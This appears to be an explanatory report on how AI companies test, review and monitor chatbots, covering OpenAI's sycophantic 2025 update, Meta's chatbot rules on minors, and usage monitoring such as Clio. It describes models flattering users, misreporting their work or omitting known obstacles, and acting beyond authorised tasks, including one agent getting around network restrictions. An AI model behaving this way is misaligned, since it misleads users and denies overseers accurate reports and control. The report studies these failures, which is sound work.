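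Other OpenAI staff had worried about such use years before. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested an earlier model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. At most a few of these cases can be due to HH, because it was fully available for only a few days. GG and its successors were in use for much longer.

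### Testers' impressions and users' ratings

OpenAI had reasonable grounds for launching HH. Users had tried it and preferred it, while the few people who objected could not say how often the problem occurred or whom it might hurt. Some tester will dislike the tone of almost any update, and a company that stopped every time would release very little. Designers can also be wrong about what their customers need. OpenAI could also reverse the update if it went badly, and soon did so.

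But the good A/B test result gave OpenAI little reason to think that the testers were mistaken, because a flattering model and a better one would both do well in such a test. The result would have been more persuasive if the testers had complained that the responses were too long, since users can judge length for themselves and designers should normally defer to them. Users are much worse at judging whether praise is deserved, since many of them asked the model because they did not know, and the people whom flattery harms most may also rate it highest.

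The same problem affects the figures on how often people came back. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and return rates had become an important measure for his product team. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company watches them because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. They often do show this, but one complaint about HH was that it tried too hard to keep the conversation going, and a model that does this could improve its return rate without being more useful.

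The ability to reverse an update is also a limited safeguard. A rollback does not help anyone who has already acted on bad advice, and it happens only if somebody notices the problem. People noticed HH because its flattery was ridiculous. GG, whose flattery was milder, had been the default for about a month without a comparable outcry.

A few experts' impressions should therefore outweigh users' measured preference when the possible harm is serious and the objection concerns something the measurement would miss or reward. Their case is stronger if several testers independently notice the same thing. Even if their impressions don't settle the matter, they can justify a short delay while somebody designs a proper test. For sycophancy, a tester could give the model the same weak business plan many times, sometimes as the user's own work and sometimes as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts.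 OpenAI could have delayed HH by a week for such a test with fairly little disruption, although it describes its choice as one between launching the model and withholding it.

The pressure from usage figures continued. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. In October, according to four employees, Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

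### The promised changes and the 2026 system cards

OpenAI promised several reforms in May 2025. Its system cards, where it publishes safety tests of its models, allow a partial check of whether it kept those promises. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers a model for ChatGPT released in May 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed in July, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September.

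| Promise in May 2025 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | No sycophancy score among the safety, health and hallucination results for GPT-5.5 Instant |
| Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as launch-blocking | Published tests of hallucination and deception; alignment tests that can block even internal use of GPT-6 Astra |
| Improve offline evaluations | Long simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance; replays of past ChatGPT conversations |
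| Improve A/B tests | A review of harmful responses during online experiments with GPT-5.5 Instant |
| Explain known limitations, even for small updates | Published declines for GPT-5.5 Instant on gore and sexual content |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing; sometimes add an opt-in trial phase | Hard to judge from test scores |

The most specific promise is the hardest to confirm. The chapter headings on safety, health and alignment that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra do not mention sycophancy either. OpenAI may well test for sycophancy without publishing the results. It publishes results on emotional reliance, but these cover only part of the problem, because a model can praise a hopeless business plan to a user who has no emotional attachment to the model.

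One clear improvement in OpenAI's A/B tests since April 2025 is that the company now checks whether responses are harmful as well as whether people like them. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though the difference was not statistically significant. In online experiments, the company saw no increase in undesirable responses. As in April 2025, the results from live users were more favourable. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

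The replays are promising too. For GPT-5.6, staff took past conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, had the new model regenerate the last response in each, and used automated labelling to count the bad ones. They forecast, for example, that unacceptable responses about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. With a good way of scoring flattery, the same method could have revealed HH's flattery before launch. It would not have shown the effects of a month of flattery, because the new model writes only one response in each conversation.

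OpenAI now also takes deception more seriously. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier flagship, misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra in coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among the precautions for Astra. However, the company introduced these precautions because of the model's hacking abilities and a security incident that summer, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a flattering chatbot today.

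OpenAI also promised to block a launch on qualitative signals alone, even when the A/B tests look good. System cards are little help in checking whether it keeps this promise, because OpenAI publishes them for models it has decided to release. Better evidence would be a model that users liked but OpenAI held back because its testers were uneasy.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did hold a model back in September 2026, but on different evidence. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. The new model did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task the user had authorised without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More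 Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original report in The Wall Street Journal did not name.

The staff who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore point to a measured decline. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, published less than four weeks earlier, included scores for honest reporting and for respecting restrictions, so OpenAI already treated both as tests a model could fail. The testers of HH had no earlier score to compare it with, so they could only describe what they had noticed.

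OpenAI also had something to lose by shelving the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping short. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". But none of these reports mentions an A/B test in which users preferred the model, so the decision does not show what OpenAI would do if it faced the conflict of April 2025 again.

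The circumstances also differed. Since July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and one had accessed an Australian health database. The company had just paused some work with its most capable models after another agent got around its network restrictions. A model that exceeds its permissions can harm outsiders and expose its developer to investigations, which gives managers a strong reason to listen to their safety staff. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so a delay did not leave customers without a recent model. The improved review probably contributed to the decision, but the incidents may have contributed more.

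In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. If the purchasing employee asked such a model to check the supplier's contract, it might answer without mentioning that it couldn't open one of the annexes. OpenAI measured this decline, disclosed it in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and released the model.

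## Meta's chatbot rules: internal reviewers approved what the public rejected

Meta offers chatbots to users aged 13 and over on its platforms Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Some of these chatbots play a friend or a romantic partner. In August 2025, Reuters revealed parts of Meta's internal rulebook for them, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". One rule allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

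Meta's reviewers had the rule in writing and approved the document that contained it, whereas OpenAI's testers in April 2025 had little more than an impression that something was wrong.

### What the rules allowed

The document is more than 200 pages long. It lists Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, as having approved the rules, according to the Reuters investigation published by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The investigation does not establish which pages each reviewer read.

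The rules allowed a chatbot to describe a child "in terms that evidence their attractiveness", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. One example of an acceptable answer praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. A companion report, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), adds that the acceptable examples included physical intimacy in role-play with a minor. On other subjects, too, the rules prohibited some content but allowed other content that was surprising.

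| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable | What Meta did after Reuters asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Romantic or sensual conversation | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable | Removed the permission |
| Health | False information, such as treating advanced colon cancer with quartz crystals | Definitive advice, such as "I recommend" | No change |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Other hate speech | No change |
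| Public figures | A false story about a living person, if labelled untrue | Nude images of Taylor Swift | No change |

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, confirmed that the document was authentic. He said the examples and notes about children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. The company declined to give Reuters the revised document.

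### How a wrong rule passes every check

Meta's staff and contractors used the standards when they built and trained the chatbots. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), the Reuters reporter explained that, in practice, an answer was "acceptable" if it was good enough that nobody would adjust the model because of it, even if it wasn't a good answer.

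Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot about a bad day at school, and it replies that it is in love with her. A contractor reviewing the exchange checks the rule, which permits romantic conversation with a child, and approves the reply. A second contractor does the same, and an auditor confirms that both applied the rule correctly.

Checking more conversations would not catch these answers, because the rulebook allows them. If 20 in every 1,000 answers to teenagers were declarations of love, contractors who checked 100,000 answers instead of 1,000 would read about 2,000 declarations and still record none as violations. The larger sample would also make Meta more confident in the result. A contractor who marked such an answer unacceptable would be right that it was unsuitable for a child, but her supervisor would have grounds to correct her for ignoring the rulebook.

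Tests that count violations of company policy have the same limit, because they count any answer the policy permits as a pass. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who was an expert witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67 per cent of the time. The university's summary does not say whether Meta had released the chatbots it tested, and a high failure rate before a launch may mean that the review is working.

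The rules also left out dangers to adults. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had not fully recovered from a stroke, messaged a Meta character called Big sis Billie. The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell on his way to catch a train there and died three days later. Horwitz found no restriction in the standards on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. A contractor who checked this conversation against the rules might have found little to correct. Four months after the death, Meta's characters were still suggesting meetings to a Reuters reporter.

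A company needs a rulebook, because contractors who rely on their own judgement will disagree with each other and train the model inconsistently. But it could also ask a few people who have never read the rules to judge a small sample of answers, and treat any disagreement with the official verdicts as a possible fault in the rules. In the example of the 14-year-old, a single parent or teacher would probably have spotted the problem.

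Outsiders could also find faults if companies published their standards. Willison (2025) wrote in a blog post, *15th August 2025*, that he understood why Meta kept the document confidential, but that such documents are among the best available descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave.

### Was it a drafting error?

Meta says the passages were a mistake and that senior policy staff never meant to authorise them. This is possible in a document of more than 200 pages, particularly as the passages contradicted policies that Meta says it already had. Reviewers may have read only the parts that concerned their own department. If so, they missed the problem, although their approval makes it look as if they accepted it.

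But the passages look deliberate. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, the document had a whole section on chats with users who describe themselves as children. Its writers supplied sample answers, explained why these were acceptable and set a stricter limit for children under 13.

Meta's explanations have also varied. A representative told Engadget that the passages were hypotheticals rather than actual policy, according to the site's article *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. However, contractors learn what to do from the hypothetical examples in a rulebook of this kind.

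Stone did not explain who had added the notes or how long they had been in the document, according to *Meta’s AI policies let chatbots get romantic with minors*, a news report on the investigation. If someone added them after the approvals, that would largely clear the reviewers. Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every version of the standards by 19 September 2025 and said he intended to find out who had approved them. A full set of dated versions would be the best evidence for or against Meta's account.

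### Commercial pressure and the objections of 2024

Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use the chatbots more. Two of them said that in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, scolded product managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

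More evidence came out in January 2026, when a court released internal emails and messages that New Mexico had obtained for its lawsuit. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Stone replied that the state was "cherry-picking documents". Zuckerberg wrote none of the cited documents, so they show only what colleagues understood him to want. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes several disputes, and the safety staff did not lose all of them.

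In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. According to a message from the following month, Zuckerberg also thought that adults should not have romantic interactions with such characters, and that the chatbots should not have sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers. Stone cites these instructions in Meta's defence, and Zuckerberg does seem to have been cautious on these points.

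The documents are less favourable to Zuckerberg on other points. A summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024 records that he wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that generative AI leaders refused and said it was Zuckerberg's decision. If this message is accurate, managers clearly overruled a staff objection to the release.

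The same exchange mentions work on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be allowed to use. This casts some doubt on the explanation that the standards contained a drafting error, because if Meta was building romantic chatbots for teenagers in early 2024, a rule allowing romantic conversation with teenagers would have matched the product. But the reported documents do not show that anyone connected this work with the wording of the standards, or that Zuckerberg saw the passage about children.

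Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also had doubts. He worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted to be known for that. He predicted a public backlash more than a year before it came, so Meta had people who could foresee the reaction.

### Were the reviewers too close to the product?

A reviewer who reads hundreds of paired examples may start to compare each acceptable answer with the worse one beside it, and stop asking whether a parent would tolerate either. Lawyers and engineers may also ask mainly whether a rule is lawful and whether contractors can apply it. If the chief ethicist reviews the document in the same way, the ethicist's approval does not help much. This explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is weak because the Reuters reports contain no account from the people who approved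 the standards.

Some of the approvers may have been used to rules for social media posts, which allow much that a company would never say itself. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform that lets a user post troubling material is in a different position from one that produces it. Familiarity with social media rules could explain why Meta didn't require its chatbots to be accurate. It explains the rule about children less well, since Horwitz was confident that Meta would have forbidden a human user to write to a child that way.

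Alison Lee, a former researcher in the responsible AI division that Meta dissolved in late 2023, now works for the Rithm Project, a nonprofit organisation whose guidelines for children's chatbots differ from Meta's. They caution against characters that pretend to be real people, claim a special connection with the user or initiate sexualised interactions. The declaration of love to the 14-year-old would go against the guideline on special connections.

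Of the three explanations, commercial pressure has the best support, although the evidence for it concerns the product as a whole and much of it comes from one side of a lawsuit. A drafting error fits the evidence least well. Commercial pressure and the reviewers' closeness to the product could easily have worked together, since managers who want fewer restrictions rarely need to overrule reviewers who already think like the product team.

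### Meta's plan to automate risk assessments

Internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) showed that, three months before the standards became public, Meta was planning to automate up to 90 per cent of risk assessments across its products. Until then, human assessors had to approve an update before Meta could send it to billions of users.

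Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then verifies that it has met these requirements. People no longer review projects by default. They still review some, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to ask for a review.

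Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that it was considering automation in areas including AI safety and risks to young people. IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* reports that Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account and said that AI was not making risk decisions. Both accounts could be accurate if the software only matches a team's answers with requirements that people wrote beforehand.

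The case for some automation is reasonable. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that people can only do so much in a given time, though she also wanted human checks on the system. Microsoft uses a questionnaire to sort its reviews too. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, was more worried about who fills in the form. He said that most engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He had seen self-assessments turn into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

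The chatbot standards complicate this debate because people approved them, which shows that human review can let a bad rule through. But a human assessor can at least notice that a requirement is absurd and take it to somebody who can change it. If an automated questionnaire had asked whether a romantic chatbot for teenagers complied with the content standards, the product team could have truthfully answered yes. An audit would find the fault only if the auditors examined the requirements as well as the decisions.

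Meta was still introducing the system in April and May 2025, and NPR's report includes no audit results, so it does not show whether the automated reviews miss more than the human reviews did.

### What changed for teenagers

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would build parental controls for its AI characters. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready. Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) reports that the suspension coincided with the start of the New Mexico case, and that in April Meta said parents would be able to see what their children discuss with its AI.

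The lawsuit was filed in December 2023, before Meta released the companions, and most of it concerns social media. New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes its two phases, a jury trial that ended on 24 March and a trial before a judge in May. The jury found that Meta had misrepresented the safety of Facebook and Instagram for young users and ordered it to pay $375 million, but did not rule on the chatbot standards or the people who approved them.

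In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a harm to the community as a whole, and ordered it to pay a further $567 million. He also dealt more directly with the chatbots, ordering Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having "romantic or sexualized interactions" with them (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). The order lasts five years, and Meta has said it will appeal. If the order stands, contractors who check conversations with children in New Mexico will need the opposite of the rule Meta's reviewers approved, and Meta will have to find the conversations that break the new rule.

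## Monitoring conversations after release: what is seen and who acts on it

After release, companies use software or staff to check conversations for rule violations, a practice called usage monitoring. It covers what users type, including situations that testers did not think of before release. But staff read very few conversations, so what they learn depends on how the company chooses which ones they read.

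### From a message to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT. Software first checks users' messages and account activity. Much of this checking uses classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a message is to belong to a category such as violence or self-harm. Other tools look for items on a blocklist or compare uploaded files with known illegal material. When something looks suspicious enough, the software flags the conversation or account.

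A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange and the conversation around it and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or refer the case for closer investigation. If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts, and tries to stop the person from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

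Investigators use structured criteria to assess the few cases that may lead to serious harm outside the chat. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". For self-harm, ChatGPT suggests crisis lines, and OpenAI may alert parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's. According to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

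This process is mainly designed to catch users who do something dangerous or forbidden. If ChatGPT misreads the supplier's contract, the purchasing employee has broken no rule and the conversation contains nothing alarming. Nothing would prompt the software to flag it, even if the mistake were expensive.

### Clio: grouping conversations without reading them

A classifier finds only the categories that somebody has defined in advance. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find uses that nobody had thought of (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). A language model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Clio turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries whose numbers are close together. A model writes a title and a description for each group. Clio then arranges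 the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a broad group, such as writing assistance, and work down to a narrow one, such as help with a dark comedy.

In ordinary research, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still includes private information. Staff therefore get an overview without reading the conversations. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since challenged this protection by studying how to extract private information from such summaries.

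To measure accuracy, the researchers generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics, which Clio reconstructed with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. This is a good result for sorting conversations by subject, but it does not measure how many harmful ones Clio finds. Clio could show Anthropic that thousands of people ask about cancellation clauses, for example, but not how many of them got a wrong answer. Artificial conversations may also be tidier than real ones.

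For safety investigations, Anthropic drops some of the privacy barriers. It keeps the small groups of conversations and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier checking them one at a time would have flagged nothing. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone based on a Clio result.

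Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers. A model rated a sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared these ratings with the classifiers' flags, group by group. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. The disagreements were more useful because they revealed the classifiers' mistakes. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons. They had flagged only 31 per cent of a group of conversations about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

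This check assumes that one model's ratings are correct, so it would not reveal a problem that both the model and the classifiers miss. Even when the classifiers fail to flag a conversation, Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, may have refused to give the user what they wanted.

Clio's most serious weakness is that it can miss rare events. It looks for patterns across many conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". It also cannot establish what a user intends or what the user does after closing the chat. If Clio finds no sign of a problem, the problem may still exist.

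### Conversations a developer cannot examine

Some customers have contracts under which the developer does not keep their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues excluded trusted organisations with such agreements from their analysis, including from the safety investigations. A law firm or hospital may have good reasons to insist on such a contract. But if the purchasing employee's company had one, the developer could not search her past conversations for the mistake. Her employer could keep its own records if she used a tool it had approved, but somebody would need time to read them.

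A developer has even less information when customers run a model on their own machines. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then use the model without sending conversations back to the developer. The developer cannot flag a message or close an account. Whoever runs the model would have to monitor its use, and someone who wants help with a crime is unlikely to do that.

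Harm that builds slowly is hard to detect even when the developer has the whole conversation. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is sleeping badly. A week later he complains about his brother, and a week after that he asks whether his neighbours could be listening to him. Each message is unremarkable, but together they might worry a friend. The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update was hard to detect for a similar reason, since a single over-enthusiastic reply does little damage.

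In a post on helping people in crisis, OpenAI said it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations and to account for suicidal intent expressed in an earlier chat. In a later post, OpenAI described tests of "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT take earlier warning signs into account, and called recognizing risk that emerges over time a difficult, long-term challenge. Any solution will require the company to connect more of what a person has written, including messages that the person considers private and that turn out to be harmless.

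### Rare problems and false flags

If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and a dangerous problem occurs in 1 of every 100,000, there are 1,000 cases a day. When a problem's base rate (its share of all conversations) is this low, a team will struggle to find the cases without also flagging many harmless conversations.

The simplest method is to read a random sample. If *p* is the base rate and *n* the number of conversations in the sample, the chance of including at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and a sample of 10,000, this is 1 − (0.99999)^10,000, or about 9.5 per cent. Reviewers who read that many conversations each day would find nothing on about nine days out of ten, and might conclude that there was no problem. For a 95 per cent chance of finding even one case, they would have to read about 300,000 a day.

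A classifier can examine every conversation. Suppose 1,000 of a day's 100 million conversations are harmful, and the classifier finds 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 900 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. If each reviewer can handle 200 flags a day, the company needs about 505 reviewers, each of whom would find fewer than two harmful conversations a day. In an eight-hour day, they would have less than two and a half minutes per flag, which is very little time to read a long conversation and look for patterns in the account.

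The company can change the threshold at which the classifier raises a flag. The figures below are also invented, but they show what the company has to choose between.

| Setting | Real cases found per day | Real cases missed | False flags | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: finds 97%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 970 | 30 | about 500,000 | 2,505 |
| Middle: finds 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 900 | 100 | about 100,000 | 505 |
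| Strict: finds 60%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 600 | 400 | about 10,000 | 53 |

A manager who chooses the strict setting saves the salaries of about 450 reviewers but misses 300 more cases a day. Reviewers never see those cases, so they cannot object. A staffing decision that accepted a known risk can later look like a failure to notice a problem.

Better classifiers make this choice easier. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced one for images of child sexual abuse. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), it flagged 48 per cent fewer images in early tests while detecting the same number of abusive ones. Reviewers could therefore find the same material by checking about half as many images. But an abusive image is usually recognisable on its own, whereas a threat in a conversation may be a joke, a line from a novel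 or a real plan.

### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates what share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The last column below converts each share into a number of people.

| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per 100 million |
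|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 70,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 150,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 150,000 |

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and used the guides to estimate how often such conversations occur. It calls the results an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. One person can show several signs, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. The figures are not diagnoses, and they do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

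Because the base rates are low, small errors can distort the estimates. OpenAI compares the problem to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its method wrongly counted 0.05 per cent of users as showing signs of psychosis or mania, about five in seven of the people in the first row would be there by mistake. The method could also miss people who hide their distress or express it in unusual ways. The estimates are better evidence that many people are affected than of exactly how many.

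OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the company's guidelines than the August 2025 version, depending on the subject. OpenAI used its own definitions for this comparison. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable responses. Their judgement is more independent, but they agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

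A year later, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Teenagers used it for under 15 minutes a day on average, and less than 2 per cent used it for more than three hours without a break, according to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* in The Indian Express. These newer figures measure time, so they don't indicate whether distress has become more or less common, and a teenager in crisis may need only a few minutes to write something an adult ought to know about.

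### The flagged messages in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August in the Superior Court in San Francisco. Their *First Amended Complaint* names OpenAI and Sam Altman among the defendants and includes claims of defective design and failure to warn.

The parents claim that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's decline but never stopped it. They say the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, a figure also reported by Fortune (2025). Tech Policy Press, quoting the lawsuit, reports that the software flagged 181 of these messages with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. According to Courthouse News, a photograph from his final conversation scored 0 per cent for self-harm risk, although the parents say it showed the means of his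 suicide.

These numbers do not show that any employee knew about Adam. Software can flag a message without sending it to a person, and the parents allege, in part, that this happened. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or flagged them for human review, and that it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

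False flags would explain why OpenAI could not have a person review every message about suicide, but they are a much weaker explanation when one account has hundreds of flags. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of messages, someone who sends 10,000 ordinary messages will collect about ten flags. A novelist writing about suicide might collect far more, but a reviewer could probably recognise the novel fairly quickly. Counting flags per account would therefore have been an easy way to decide which conversations a person should read.

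OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it called the death a tragedy and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he started using it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's further argument that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

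The 100 referrals support OpenAI's claim that its safeguards were working at least some of the time. They also suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger, which makes it harder to argue that there was nothing to notice. In its post about people in crisis, OpenAI acknowledged that its software had sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated its severity. This could explain the photograph's score, but not what happened to the 377 messages that the software flagged.

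If the parents' figures are correct, the software had recorded the danger, possibly without any member of staff knowing. The case therefore does not fit neatly among problems that a team fails to see, accepts or is overruled on. A better classifier would have helped with the photograph. For the other messages, OpenAI needed a rule that sent the conversation to a person with the authority to act.

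OpenAI has since allowed parents to link their accounts to a teenager's, and may notify them if its software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media tested this with more than a dozen accounts. It found that alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all, The Indian Express reports. OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the controls were active. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough, but none had produced a timely alert.

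A dozen test accounts are too few for a reliable failure rate, and teenagers in real distress may write differently from testers. But the test also covered delivery of the warning to the parent, where a delay would not show up in a classifier's accuracy score.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at a local school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

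Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the attacker's account in June 2025 and that human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed.

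Other accounts describe a sharper disagreement. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Standard, about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided against it. Victims and witnesses who have sued OpenAI claim that an internal safety team recommended a referral and that leaders vetoed it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia filed its own suit in California in September 2026. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province also says leaders rejected an internal recommendation.

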